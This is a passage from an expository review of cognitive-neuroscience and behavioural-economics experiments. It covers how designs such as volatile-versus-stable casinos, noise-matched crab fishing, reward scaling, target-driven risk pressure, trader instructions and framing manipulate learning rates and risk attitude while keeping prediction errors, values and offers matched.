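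Rats make a similar distinction without instructions. In a study described by Bordeaux Neurocampus, a French neuroscience centre, rats chose between two levers with different chances of reward. They revised their expectations gradually when rewards came at random, and learned faster when the rules had changed. But an animal without instructions has to infer the difference from the outcomes it gets, so the outcome sequences must differ, and experimenters can't easily match them.

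### Two casinos in random order

A learning rate that depends on the meaning of single events is hard to hold steady for a whole block. Experimenters can instead teach people that one place requires faster learning than another. Simoens, Verguts and Braem did this in three online experiments in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024). Players switched at random between two casinos, each with its own pair of slot machines, and recognised the casino from its picture, its position on the screen and the colour of the machines.

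In the stable casino, the better machine stayed the same for a whole block. In the volatile casino, the better machine paid out with 90% probability and the other with 10%, and the machines swapped probabilities every 16 to 24 visits. In their results, Simoens, Verguts and Braem give the stable casino's probabilities as 80% and 20% in all three experiments. But in their methods, they give 75% and 25% for Experiment 1 and say they widened the gap afterwards because people had earned slightly less in the stable casino. The methods are probably correct, since they explain the change.

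They chose the probabilities by simulating delta-rule learners with many combinations of learning rate and inverse temperature, so that the best learner would earn about the same in each casino. For example, someone who always picks the better machine in the stable casino, where it wins 80% of the time, wins 16 times in 20 visits on average. In the volatile casino, she would win 18 times if she always chose correctly, and each wrong choice lowers that total by 0.8 on average. She can therefore make two or three wrong choices after each swap and still win as often as in the stable casino. If the better machine in the stable casino wins only 75% of the time, she can make nearly four.

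Prediction errors can differ even when earnings are equal. Once a player has settled on the better machine, errors average 0.32 in size if that machine pays 80% of the time and 0.18 if it pays 90%. In the volatile casino, larger errors also cluster after each swap.

People learned faster in the volatile casino, even though they rarely stayed in either casino for more than a few trials. Simoens, Verguts and Braem used a Bayesian fit to estimate separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. In Experiment 1, with 36 people, the posterior probability that the learning rate was higher in the volatile casino was 0.96 for each type of error. In Experiments 2 and 3, with 51 and 129 people, it was above 0.99 for each. A probability of 0.95 corresponds roughly to a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

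The random order makes it unlikely that a general state such as alertness caused the difference, because such a state would affect both casinos. A learning rate that rises after any large recent error would also affect both. Simoens, Verguts and Braem tested this second explanation with a model in which one shared learning rate followed the size of recent errors. It explained people's choices less well than a model with a separate rate for each casino. But players may have adjusted each casino's rate according to the recent errors there. In Experiment 3, a model that worked this way fitted about as well as one with a single fixed rate per casino, although a model with separate fixed rates for positive and negative errors fitted better than either.

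The difference in learning rates seemed to grow over blocks, even though each block introduced new machines. The posterior probability that it grew was 0.98 in Experiment 3 and an inconclusive 0.89 in Experiment 2. Growth suggests that people were learning about the casinos themselves, because what they had learned about earlier pairs of machines was no longer useful.

The inverse temperature probably changed too, but the reported results conflict on the direction. The posterior probability that choices were less consistent in the volatile casino was 0.99 in Experiment 1, 0.927 in Experiment 2 and 0.929 in Experiment 3. However, Simoens, Verguts and Braem checked their method with simulations that used average inverse temperatures from Experiment 1 of 3.5 in the stable casino and 4.5 in the volatile one, which implies that choices were more consistent in the volatile casino. Either way, the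 learning phase doesn't isolate the learning rate, and a difference in activation could come from the change in choice consistency.

### Does the learned rate survive when the casinos become identical?

At the end of Experiment 3, Simoens, Verguts and Braem gave both casinos the same schedule without telling the players, and kept the pictures, positions and colours as they were. In each casino, one machine paid 85% of the time and the other 15%, and the machines swapped these rates twice in about 100 visits. Players differed in which casino they had learned was volatile, so no particular picture or colour went with faster learning across the group. The only systematic difference between the casinos was what players had learned about them.

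If learned rates carry over, people should still learn faster in the formerly volatile casino. The evidence for this was weak. The posterior probability of a higher learning rate there was 0.312 for positive errors, which means a lower rate was more likely, and 0.905 for negative errors. In the trials before the second swap, the probabilities were 0.263 and 0.95. The difference in choice consistency did not carry over, since the probability that choices were less consistent in the formerly volatile casino was only 0.206.

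There is weak evidence of the same early difference in people's choices. After the first swap, more people in the formerly volatile casino had switched to the newly better machine by the third and fourth visits (p = 0.033 and 0.045). But Simoens, Verguts and Braem looked at the early trials only after seeing the main result, and they didn't correct these tests for multiple comparisons.

Another reason for caution is that the effect seemed smaller after the researchers doubled the sample. The planned sample gave a posterior probability close to 0.9 for negative errors, so they ran the experiment again with the same number of people and combined the data. If the true effect had been as large as it first appeared, the probability should have risen to about 0.965, but it stayed near 0.9.

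A model with separate parameters for each casino still fitted the choices best in this phase, which shows that many individuals behaved differently in the two casinos, though not necessarily in the same direction. The experiment suggests a small carry-over for negative errors that faded as people adjusted to the new schedule. The effect would be difficult to use in a scanner because it is largest in the first 60 or 70 visits to each casino. An experimenter could alternate short matched blocks with more training in the original casinos, but players might then notice the change of schedule.

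### Identical first errors

*Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* (Simoens, Braem and colleagues, 2025) avoids the fading by using only the first outcome of each visit to a location. Players fished for crabs at six locations around an island. On each trial they dropped a cage, and five crabs then appeared together somewhere on the seabed. The crabs' average position was random on each visit but stayed fixed until the player left.

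The locations differed in how widely that average varied between visits and how widely the crabs scattered around it. At low-noise locations, the standard deviations were 18.75% of the screen width for the average and 6.25% for the scatter. These values were swapped at high-noise locations. The Kalman equation gives a best learning rate after the first drop of 0.9 at a low-noise location and 0.1 at a high-noise one.

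Every visit began with the cage in the centre of the screen, and the player couldn't move it until after the first drop. This reset provides the match that the earlier slot-machine example lacked. The first prediction is identical at low-noise and high-noise locations, and the errors have the same distribution because swapping the two standard deviations doesn't change their combined effect. The first catch also has the same distribution, and only the amount that people should learn from the first outcome differs.

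Simoens and colleagues say that the total variance was the same at all locations, including a medium-noise pair where both standard deviations were 12.5%. By these figures, the standard deviations add up to the same total but the variances don't, so the first errors should be about 11% less spread out at the medium-noise locations than at the low- and high-noise ones. The comparison between low and high noise is therefore better matched.

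People learned more from the first outcome at low-noise locations than at high-noise ones, both in an experiment with 50 people (t(49) = 2.9) and in a second with 53 people in a scanner (t(52) = 3.8). The first errors matched, so their size can't explain the difference. In the scanner experiment, the difference grew over the session, which fits the idea that people were gradually learning how fast to learn.

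Simoens and colleagues analysed brain activity at the moment people arrived at a location, before any crabs appeared. They tested whether the pattern of activity across neighbouring voxels was more similar for locations that called for the same learning rate. In the central orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, this similarity increased from the first half of the session to the second (t(48) = 3.1). The two low-noise locations were next to each other on the island, and so were the two high-noise ones, so position could explain some of the similarity. But a response to position should have been present from the start, and the similarity based on position didn't increase.

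Expected reward is harder to rule out because only the first catch is matched. By a rough calculation, someone who had found the crabs' exact average position would catch about 78% of them at a low-noise location and 41% at a high-noise one. People could learn this over the session, just as they learned the learning rates. The orbitofrontal pattern might therefore reflect how many crabs people expect to catch. Simoens and colleagues say it could represent the statistics of a location instead of the learning rate. To separate expected reward from learning rate, an experimenter could pay more per crab at high-noise locations, or end every visit after the second drop and pay only for the first.

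They also measured how the ventral striatum responded to the first error. At low-noise locations, its activity fell more steeply with the distance between cage and crabs in the second half of the session than in the first (t(48) = 2.3, p = 0.027). This relationship didn't change significantly at the other locations. The result could mean that the striatum responds more strongly to errors when people learn more from them. In rats, by contrast, Mah and colleagues found that dopamine release followed errors in the same way at fast and slow learning rates. But Simoens and colleagues hadn't predicted the direction of their effect, so it needs replication before it can count strongly against the rat data.

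### What each design holds fixed

The matched quantity in each experiment determines which explanations remain for a difference in activation.

| Experiment | What it matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nassar and colleagues, cannon task | Frequency of rare events; success still unknown when the ball lands | Drift of the aim, uncertainty on ordinary trials, size of the next movement |
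| d'Acremont and Bossaerts, robot task | Size and frequency of unexpected jumps | Movements back, difficulty, errors of people who overreact |
| O'Reilly and colleagues, coloured dots | Surprising locations occur with and without updating | Colour of the dot |
| *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, final phase | Reward probabilities and number of swaps | Learned expectations about each casino; the learning rates converge |
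| Simoens and colleagues, first drop at low and high noise | Starting prediction, prediction errors and first catch | Expected later catches, position on the island |

None of these experiments changes only what people are told. Nassar and colleagues explained each condition in advance but also changed the cannon's behaviour, so the difference in learning may come partly from the explanation and partly from experience.

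An experimenter could separate them by ending a run immediately after a surprising ball. Before the run, she tells the player either that the cannon sometimes changes its aim or that some balls go astray. Ten cannonballs land near 40 degrees and the eleventh lands at 130 degrees. The player moves the shield once more and the run ends. Both instructions fit everything the player has seen, because only the next ball would show whether the aim had changed. By the rules in the first table, the player should move the shield almost 90 degrees if told that the aim sometimes changes, and about 1 degree if told that some balls go astray.

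To match the prediction error as well, the experimenter would have to place the shield at 40 degrees before the last ball, just as Simoens and colleagues fixed the position of the first cage. Some runs would have to end after an ordinary ball, or players would learn to expect a surprise at the end. This design would yield only one useful trial per run, and players would need enough practice with a visible cannon to believe both instructions. Players would still move the shield by different amounts under the two instructions.

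## What do reward scale and stakes do to learning rate and risk attitude?

Experimenters can also try to change a learner's learning rate or risk attitude by changing the size or spread of the rewards. Values and prediction errors are hardest to keep matched under this manipulation because they depend on the rewards. If every payout is ten times larger, values and prediction errors also grow tenfold, even in a learner whose parameters stay the same.

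### Multiplying every amount by ten

If we multiply a delta-rule learner's starting expectation and all her payouts by ten and keep her learning rate the same, her value and prediction error on each trial also grow tenfold. Her best learning rate doesn't change, because it is P/(P + σ²) in the Kalman equation and both variances grow a hundredfold. Changing only the scale is therefore a poor way to change the learning rate, and it also means that values and prediction errors no longer match.

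Risk attitude behaves similarly if utility follows a power function. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every utility by 10^ρ, since (10x)^ρ = 10^ρ × x^ρ, so the preferred option stays the same. For example, a player with ρ = 0.5 and β = 1 might choose between a sure 30 points and a machine that pays 100 points half the time.

| | Original amounts | Ten times the amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the sure amount | 5.48 | 17.32 |
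| Expected utility of the machine | 5.00 | 15.81 |
| Difference | 0.48 | 1.51 |
| Probability of taking the sure amount | 0.62 | 0.82 |

She prefers the sure amount at both scales, but at the larger scale the difference in utility is 3.16 times as large (the square root of 10), so she chooses the sure amount more consistently. Raising β from 1 to 3.16 at the original scale would have the same effect.

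Real players may adjust to the larger numbers and choose no more consistently than before, which can also mislead the experimenter. If this player still took the sure amount 62% of the time at the larger scale, a fit with β fixed at 1 could raise the estimate of ρ to about 0.56, even though her preference hasn't changed. The experimenter should let β differ between blocks, or divide the amounts in each block by the largest one before computing utilities.

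### Wider rewards, slower learning

In *Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven learning in humans*, Diederen and Schultz (2015) changed the spread of rewards but kept the means the same. They asked 31 people to predict the next reward on a scale from 0 to 100. The rewards came from six distributions, each with a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 15 and a mean of 35 or 65. Each distribution supplied 42 rewards, and two distributions alternated in short runs within a session. Before each prediction, a green bar showed whether the spread was small, medium or large. Afterwards, the screen showed the reward and the prediction error.

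Diederen and Schultz paired each spread with both means, so average reward matched across spreads, but wider spreads produced larger prediction errors. The means stayed 30 points apart, so a wider spread also made each reward a less reliable guide to the mean. In effect, the experiment increased observation noise as well as reward scale, and a good learner should respond to the added noise.

Suppose a learner's initial estimate of the mean reward is 50, and her uncertainty about the mean has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the mean doesn't drift, the Kalman equations give a learning rate of 1/(n + σ²/225) for the nth reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The rate for the first reward is 0.90 if σ is 5 and 0.50 if σ is 15. By the tenth reward, the two rates are 0.10 and 0.09. If her initial uncertainty had been proportional to σ, the rate for each reward would have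 been the same in both cases.

Participants' starting learning rates fell as the spread grew (F(2,60) = 11.1), although 9 of the 31 showed no decrease. When Diederen and Schultz left out the first ten trials, a model with a separate starting rate for each spread still fitted better. People therefore seem to have kept adjusting for the spread longer than the ideal learner would.

Learning also slowed down over the 42 trials. To separate this decay from the effect of the spread, Diederen and Schultz used a model with two equations:

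V(t+1) = V(t) + α(t)δ(t)/ω

α(t+1) = η|δ(t)/ω|/100 + (1 − η)α(t)

The first equation divides each error by a scaling factor, ω = (1 − ν) + ν log(SD), where SD is the standard deviation of the rewards received so far. The learner ignores the spread of rewards when ν = 0 and divides errors by log(SD) when ν = 1. The second equation makes the learning rate follow the size of recent errors, and η sets how quickly. Errors are small compared with the 100-point scale, so the learning rate usually falls.

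The average fitted ν was 0.51. With ν = 0.5 and natural logarithms, ω is 1.30 at a spread of 5 and 1.85 at a spread of 15. If α is 0.5, an error of 10 points moves the prediction by 3.8 points in the narrow distribution and 2.7 in the wide one.

Decay affected accuracy at every spread, whereas scaling had a clear effect only at the two larger ones. People with a ν of about 0.5 predicted the means best, and the seven who scaled errors by more than the full logarithm did worse. But the evidence for scaling depends partly on how one penalises complex models. Under the stricter of two criteria, the model with scaling scored best only after Diederen and Schultz removed three parameters for people's initial guesses about the spread.

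### A smaller error or a lower learning rate?

The first equation multiplies the error by α and divides it by ω. A learner could divide the error by ω and then apply α, or apply a learning rate of α/ω to the raw error, and the update would be the same. In the example above, the learner might reduce an error of 10 to 7.7 or 5.4 and then take half of that, or leave the error at 10 and take 38% or 27%. Diederen and Schultz acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

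Brain activity might, because the possibilities predict different patterns:

| What a region's activity follows | Slope of activity against δ when rewards are more spread out | Average activity when rewards are more spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signed error | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Signed error divided by the spread | Shallower | Unchanged |
| Update, αδ, with a lower α | Shallower | Unchanged |
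| Learning rate | Zero in both | Lower |

A shallower slope therefore rules out a raw error signal, but it doesn't tell a rescaled error from an update.

In *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016) repeated the task with 27 people in a scanner. Learning rates again fell as the spread grew. In the ventral striatum and the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons, activity rose more steeply with the prediction error when the spread was small. After the researchers removed what raw and rescaled errors had in common, only rescaled errors still explained midbrain activity. The evidence is weaker for the ventral striatum, where they found this result only when they limited the search to the area that had already shown the effect.

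They also tested whether activity in these regions might reflect the update, which is the error multiplied by the learning rate. If it did, the slope relating activity to error should have become shallower as the learning rate decayed over the trials. Including the decaying learning rate explained activity no better than leaving it out. This favours a rescaled error, although a failure to improve the fit is only modest evidence.

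The paper's case against a learning-rate signal is less complete. Activity in the visual cortex and cerebellum followed the trial-by-trial learning rate, and this relationship didn't depend on the spread. But the test compared only the slopes of this relationship. A region that represents a different learning rate for each spread should also differ in its average activity. Comparing average activity would be confounded, though, because errors were also larger when the spread was wide.

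A response that levels off for large errors could also produce the shallower slopes. Suppose a region's response is proportional to errors of up to 10 points in either direction and stays constant beyond that. If errors follow a bell curve, the fitted slope is 95% of the true one at a spread (standard deviation) of 5 points, 68% at 10 and 50% at 15, even though the region has not adapted. The experimenter could check this by comparing slopes only for errors of up to 10 points, which occur at every spread.

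The payment rule may also have given people a reason to rescale that had nothing to do with learning. On a fifth of the trials, which they couldn't identify in advance, their pay depended on how many standard deviations their prediction was from the mean. Diederen and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Dopamine neurons that adjust to the range

Recordings from monkeys avoid the problem of responses levelling off. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) showed one monkey three images, each followed half the time by a fixed amount of juice (0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 millilitres). When the juice came, it exceeded the expected amount by 0.025, 0.075 or 0.25 millilitres. These prediction errors varied tenfold, but the 57 recorded neurons responded almost identically on average.

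The neurons hadn't reached their limit after the images, since they could fire more strongly when juice came without any announcement. Most also fired more for 0.5 millilitres of unannounced juice than for 0.05. Tobler and colleagues concluded that the neurons adjust their sensitivity according to which rewards are likely. They found limited evidence that the adjustment depends on the difference between the possible amounts, not their average.

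This experiment varied the amount of juice but matched its probability and the rank of each outcome, since the juice was always the better of two possibilities. The monkeys already knew the images well, so the recordings don't show whether the adjustment changes how fast an animal learns.

The results fit well with Mah and colleagues' finding in rats that the slope of dopamine responses to prediction errors stayed the same when the learning rate changed but the range of rewards did not. Dopamine neurons may therefore rescale prediction errors to the range of possible rewards, while something else sets the learning rate.

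If so, the experimenter has to match the raw size of errors across blocks when studying a region that follows raw errors, and their size relative to each block's spread when studying one that rescales them. When the spreads differ, only an error of zero can match on both.

### Real and hypothetical stakes

If utility is a power function of reward, multiplying every reward by the same factor doesn't change preferences. People's choices don't always follow this rule. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a list of ten choices between a safer option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment was the same for both options and rose from 10% to 100% down the list.

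Someone who cares only about the average payment takes the safer option in the first four rows. Someone with ρ = 0.5 takes it in the first six, whatever the scale. But Holt and Laury found that people took the safer option about five times at the original amounts, six times when real payments were 20 times as large, and seven times when they were 90 times as large. Increasing hypothetical payments by the same factors made little difference. Raising real stakes therefore seems to change risk attitude, so a single ρ can't describe a person at every scale.

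In 2005, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues objected that every participant had faced the low real stakes before the high ones, so the order could explain part of the increase in risk aversion. Their own experiment confirmed that order mattered. Holt and Laury replied with new data in which separate groups faced the different stakes. Risk aversion still rose as real stakes increased, but not as hypothetical stakes did.

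The design matches probabilities, ranks and the ratios between amounts, but it can't match the amounts or their subjective values. Comparing real with hypothetical payments at the same high scale would match every number on the screen. But only the real payments would offer the prospect of winning a large sum, and many brain regions would presumably respond to that.

According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, dopamine neurons respond more strongly to the same prediction error in reward amount where the utility function is steep than where it is flat. If higher stakes move the rewards to a flatter part of the function, the same error in money becomes a smaller error in utility.

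### The same gambles among different amounts

A better way to change the context is to keep some gambles the same and change the others. Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, asked people to choose between a sure amount and a lottery. They included the same 30 choices, which they call common trials, in two conditions with different payoff ranges. They theorize that the brain has limited precision in perceiving amounts and devotes most of it to the amounts it encounters most often. If so, the same extra dollar should affect choices more when the payoffs span a narrow range.

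Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023) reanalysed the data and described the design in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*. The lottery paid its prize half the time and nothing otherwise. In the narrow condition, the prize was between $16 and $24 and the sure amount between $8 and $12. In the wide condition, these ranges were $8 to $32 and $4 to $16. Each of 150 people made 300 choices in one condition and then 300 in the other, and half started with the narrow condition. The common trials came after the first 30 choices in each condition, to give people time to adapt.

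On the trials common to both conditions, an extra dollar in the sure amount raised the probability of choosing it by 18.6 percentage points in the narrow condition and 13.7 in the wide one. The amounts, probabilities and ratios on these trials matched across conditions, so Frydman and Jin could attribute the difference to the other trials.

But this difference looks more like a change in β than in risk attitude. In the estimates that Hertel and colleagues reproduced, people in the wide condition were also less sensitive to the lottery prize. An extra dollar in the prize raised the probability of choosing the lottery by 7.4 percentage points in the narrow condition and 5.1 in the wide one. We calculate from the same estimates that, in both conditions, people would choose a $20 lottery half the time when the sure amount was about $9.50. People were therefore about equally averse to risk in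 both conditions, but less consistent when the payoffs varied more. If someone had scanned them, a difference in activation on the trials common to both conditions would be weak evidence of a difference in risk attitude.

Frydman and Jin's second experiment was better suited to changing risk attitude. They kept the range of payoffs the same but made high amounts more common in one condition and low amounts more common in the other. Their theory predicts that when high amounts are common, people will distinguish them more precisely and find the top prize more attractive. As predicted, people offered identical choices took the lottery more often after adapting to high amounts.

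Hertel and colleagues dispute both results. In the first experiment, they found no sign that people's sensitivity changed in the predicted way between trial 31 and trial 300. The difference between conditions was also no longer significant once they controlled for the amounts on the previous trial. They conclude that people were reacting to the last choice they had seen and had not learned the range. In the second experiment, they found no difference in risk taking before people switched conditions, and people were less sensitive to the amounts they saw more often.

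The criticism of the second experiment is more serious for anyone who wants to change risk attitude. The first experiment's result may still hold. If people adapt within the first 30 trials, their sensitivity needn't change afterwards. The amounts on the previous trial also differ between the conditions by design, so including them in the analysis makes the difference harder to detect even if it is real. When Hertel and colleagues analysed both halves of the experiment together, the difference in sensitivity to the sure amount shrank from 4.9 to 1.4 points. If only the last trial mattered, its effect should have been just as strong after the switch, so slow adaptation to the new range seems a more natural explanation, though the drop could also be due to chance.

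The two explanations call for different block designs. If only the previous trial matters, the experimenter can alternate short blocks, which limits the effect of scanner drift, and match the trial before each test gamble across conditions. If people adapt slowly to a range, short blocks will make the two conditions less distinct.

She also has to consider each prize's rank within its condition. A $22 prize is larger than 75% of the prizes in the narrow condition but only 58% of those in the wide one. A brain region that adjusts to the range, as the monkeys' dopamine neurons did, would respond differently to the same prize even if risk attitude stayed the same. Test gambles near the middle of both ranges, such as a $20 lottery against a sure $10, match across conditions in rank as well as amount.

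Probabilities need the same care. *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) found that people's valuations were more sensitive to probabilities they expected to encounter more often. In Walasek and Stewart's earlier experiments, the surrounding gains and losses similarly influenced the loss-aversion parameter λ.

### The same gambles with a target to reach

An experimenter can change what the player needs instead of changing the surrounding amounts. Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making*, took this idea from animals that must find enough food to survive a cold night. An animal that is still far short of the food it needs at dusk may do better to pursue a large but unlikely meal than a small and likely one.

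They scanned 18 people over 24 blocks of eight choices. Each choice was between a safer option, with a high chance of a small reward, and a riskier one, with a lower chance of a large reward. The same eight choices appeared in every block in a random order. People kept the points from a block only if they reached its target, and there were four levels of target. Kolling and colleagues define risk pressure as

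risk pressure = (target − points already earned) / trials remaining

Suppose the target is 300 points and one trial remains. The safer option offers 60 points with a probability of 0.8, and the riskier one offers 120 with a probability of 0.3. If the player has 250 points, the risk pressure is 50 and either win would reach the target. The safer option would bring her total to 310 with a probability of 0.8, so it is worth 248 points on average, while the riskier one is worth 111. If she has 220 points, the risk pressure is 80 and winning the safer option would still leave her short of the target, so it is worth nothing, while the riskier one is worth 102 points on average.

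People behaved much like this. They generally preferred the safer option but chose the riskier one more often as risk pressure rose (t(17) = 6.88), even when Kolling and colleagues controlled for the amounts and probabilities on offer.

Identical offers had different subjective values in different blocks. In the example, the player maximises her average winnings in both cases, so her attitude to risk stays the same even though her choice reverses. An experimenter who ignored the target and fitted ρ to the points on offer would conclude that ρ had risen from below 1.4 to above 1.4. The task clearly changes how people choose between identical gambles, but it may do so by changing what those gambles are worth.

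Kolling and colleagues also tried to match expected winnings. When the target was high, they multiplied the points people won in a successful block, so that every block was worth about the same at the start. This removes one explanation for differences between targets, but the multiplier also changes the reward scale, because each point is worth more money in a block with a high target. Expected winnings also stop matching as soon as people start to win or lose, so the brain analysis included the expected reward at the end of the block as a separate variable.

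Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex rose with risk pressure when people chose the safer option and fell with it when they chose the riskier one. The region was also more active overall when people chose the riskier option. Comparing average activity between high-pressure and low-pressure blocks could hide the effect of pressure, because the two opposite relationships might cancel. It could also show a difference only because people took more risks under pressure.

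The lateral frontal pole, at the front of the brain, is a better candidate for tracking the need to take risks, because its activity rose with risk pressure whichever option people chose. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell as the context favoured the riskier option more strongly, also regardless of the choice. Since the value of the options changed with the context too, none of these signals clearly reflects risk attitude.

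The first trials in each block are the best matched in this task, because nobody has won or lost anything yet, expected winnings are equal, and risk pressure depends only on the target. But each person has only 24 such trials, divided among four targets, and the multiplier still differs.

An experimenter could test whether pressure changes risk attitude by adding a few gambles that pay separate money and don't count towards the target. Their amounts, probabilities and consequences would be the same under high and low pressure. If people also took more risks on these gambles when they were far from the target, their risk attitude would have changed, whereas if they took more risks only on the gambles that counted, they would just have worked out what they needed to win.

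## Can instructions change risk attitude on identical gambles?

Raising the stakes or setting a target changes both how people gamble and what each gamble is worth to them, but an instruction can leave the gambles unchanged. The experimenter shows the same list of gambles in two blocks, in different random orders, and changes only how she asks the player to think about them. Every amount and probability then appears equally often in both blocks and has the same rank in each. She can also draw the results in advance, so that a gamble that wins in one block would win in the other. No other manipulation matches the offers so closely. The list has to be long, though, or the player may remember their first answers and repeat them.

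### Thinking like a trader

The standard example is an experiment that Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues published in 2009. Participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, under two different instructions. According to Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2019), in *Loss Aversion Correlates With the Propensity to Deploy Model-Based Control*, one instruction was to attend only to the current choice, and the other was to consider it alongside all their past and future choices, as a trader does with a portfolio.

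The model combined the utility function from the first section, with loss aversion λ and an exponent ρ, with a softmax rule. It used the same ρ for gains and losses because, as Solway and colleagues explain, a separate exponent for losses trades off against λ. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of winning $10 or losing $6. With λ = 2 and ρ = 1, the loss weighs as much as a $12 gain. With λ = 1 and an exponent of 1.4 for losses only, it weighs about as much (6^1.4 ≈ 12.3). Choices about this gamble can't distinguish these two explanations, so if an instruction changed only the curvature for losses, the fitted λ would probably change.

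Loss aversion was lower under the trader instruction (t = 5.40, 45 people), according to slides published by the NIH, the US government's medical research agency. That t-value implies an average fall of about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly four in five people became less loss averse. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues presented the effect as selective, meaning that λ changed and the other parameters largely did not. If so, the instruction made people more willing to gamble when they could lose money, but it is not a way to change ρ.

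It is less clear that λ itself changed. Consider a player with λ = 2 and ρ = 1 who can win $12 or lose $8 on a coin toss. One toss is worth ½ × 12 − ½ × 16 = −2 to her, so she refuses it. If she combines two tosses, she wins $24 a quarter of the time, wins $4 half the time and loses $16 a quarter of the time, which is worth 6 + 2 − 8 = 0. She is now indifferent, and an experimenter who fits each gamble separately will estimate her λ at 1.5. The more gambles she pools, the closer the estimate gets to 1. Her dislike of losses hasn't changed, but she applies it to the total instead of to each toss. Paying out only one randomly chosen gamble would remove the reason for pooling, although people might pool anyway.

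### Arousal and the amygdala

Sokol-Hessner and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal because of sweating. Losses were more arousing per dollar than gains, though the evidence is modest. The NIH slides give t(28) = 1.89 with a one-sided p-value, and the two-sided value would be about 0.07. The trader instruction reduced the difference between losses and gains.

These responses came after the outcome, and the outcomes can differ between blocks even when the gambles are the same. People see a win or a loss only if they accept the gamble, and they accept more gambles when λ is lower. Solway and colleagues paired each possible gain with losses from a quarter of its size to twice its size, so a $10 gain was paired with losses of $2.50, $3.75, $5 and so on. A player with λ = 1.9 accepts the first three, with an average loss of $3.75. With λ = 1.3 she accepts the first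 five, and the average loss is $5. If the skin responded equally to every loss, the response per dollar would be a quarter smaller in the second case, while the response to gains wouldn't change. The experimenter can avoid this by comparing only gambles that the player accepted in both blocks.

In *Emotion regulation reduces loss aversion and decreases amygdala responses to losses*, Sokol-Hessner, Camerer and Phelps (2012) gave people the two instructions while scanning their brains. They focused on the amygdala, a small structure in the temporal lobe that responds to threats, among other things. People who were more loss averse had stronger amygdala responses to losses relative to gains. People whose loss aversion fell more under the trader instruction also had a larger drop in the amygdala's response to losses, but not to gains.

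Larger losses under the trader instruction would probably weaken this result, because they should raise the amygdala's response. More frequent losses could contribute to it if the amygdala responds less to each loss as losses become familiar.

The instruction also raised average activity in the dorsolateral and ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, both during choices and at outcomes. Comparing only block averages would have identified these regions, but they may have little to do with loss aversion, since a person following an instruction needs to keep it in mind at both times.

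### Identical shocks with a different cause

An instruction can also change what people believe about events that are the same in both sessions. Pammi, Ruiz and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth Shocks on Loss Aversion*, scanned 17 people while they accepted or refused gambles with even odds, and analysed data from 15 of them. Each person completed two sessions of four runs, with 64 gambles per run. In both sessions, they started the runs with €20, €10, €30 and €30. In one session, they believed that their own choices had caused these changes. In the other, they knew that the experimenter set the amounts. Nobody saw the result of any gamble during a run, so the outcomes people saw during runs couldn't differ between sessions.

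Pammi and colleagues report that people were more loss averse after the €10 loss when they believed they had caused it. They found no such difference after the gain. Their estimates of λ from everyone's choices combined suggest another explanation:

| | Run 1 (€20) | Run 2 (€10) | Run 3 (€30) | Run 4 (€30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session: own choices seem to change the money | 2.06 | 2.54 | 2.55 | 2.75 |
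| Second session: experimenter sets the money | 2.58 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.76 |

After the loss, λ was slightly lower in the session where people felt responsible. Pammi and colleagues report an effect on the change in λ from run 1 to run 2, which was 0.48 in that session and 0.05 in the other. But λ already differed between the sessions in run 1, before the loss. Everyone did the session where they felt responsible first, so its unusually low run 1 value of 2.06 comes from the first 64 gambles people made in the experiment. They may have become more cautious with practice.

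The brain results don't match the λ estimates either. Pammi and colleagues measured "neural loss aversion", or how much more steeply activity falls with possible losses than it rises with possible gains. It was greater in the ventral prefrontal cortex and several other regions when people felt responsible, but only in run 2. In run 1, where the combined estimates of λ differed most, no region differed significantly. Pammi and colleagues attribute the prefrontal result to people's sense of agency, but feedback could also explain it. In the first session people had just heard how their gambles had turned out, whereas in the second they heard nothing until the end. Reversing the session order for half the participants and giving everyone feedback at the same points would remove the order and feedback problems.

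### The same money, kept or lost

Framing experiments change the description of an option but not the money. De Martino, Kumaran and colleagues (2006), in *Frames, Biases, and Rational Decision-Making in the Human Brain*, scanned 20 people who began each trial with a sum such as £50 and were told they couldn't keep all of it. The sure option was described as either "keep £20" or "lose £30". The alternative was a gamble with the same expected value, such as a 40% chance of keeping all £50 and a 60% chance of losing it. People gambled on about 43% of trials when the sure option said "keep" and 62% when it said "lose".

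If we fit ρ to the final amounts, it has to be below 1 in the "keep" trials and above 1 in the "lose" trials. But a player with ρ = 0.5 throughout would also switch if the wording changed what she counts as a loss. Measured from zero, the sure £20 has a utility of √20 = 4.5 and the gamble has 0.4 × √50 = 2.8, so she takes the sure amount. Measured from £50, the sure option is a loss of £30 with a utility of −5.5λ and the gamble has −0.6 × √50 × λ = −4.2λ, so she gambles. λ multiplies both utilities, so it doesn't affect which is better. The wording may therefore change the reference point without changing any parameter.

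De Martino and colleagues also compared choices within each frame. The amygdala was more active when people chose in line with the frame, taking the sure amount in "keep" trials and gambling in "lose" trials. The anterior cingulate was more active when they chose against it. Both sets of choices include "keep" and "lose" trials, so a general response to the word "lose" cancels out. However, the comparison separates choices by whether people followed the frame, so it can't identify a region whose average activity depends on risk attitude.

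### Whose perspective?

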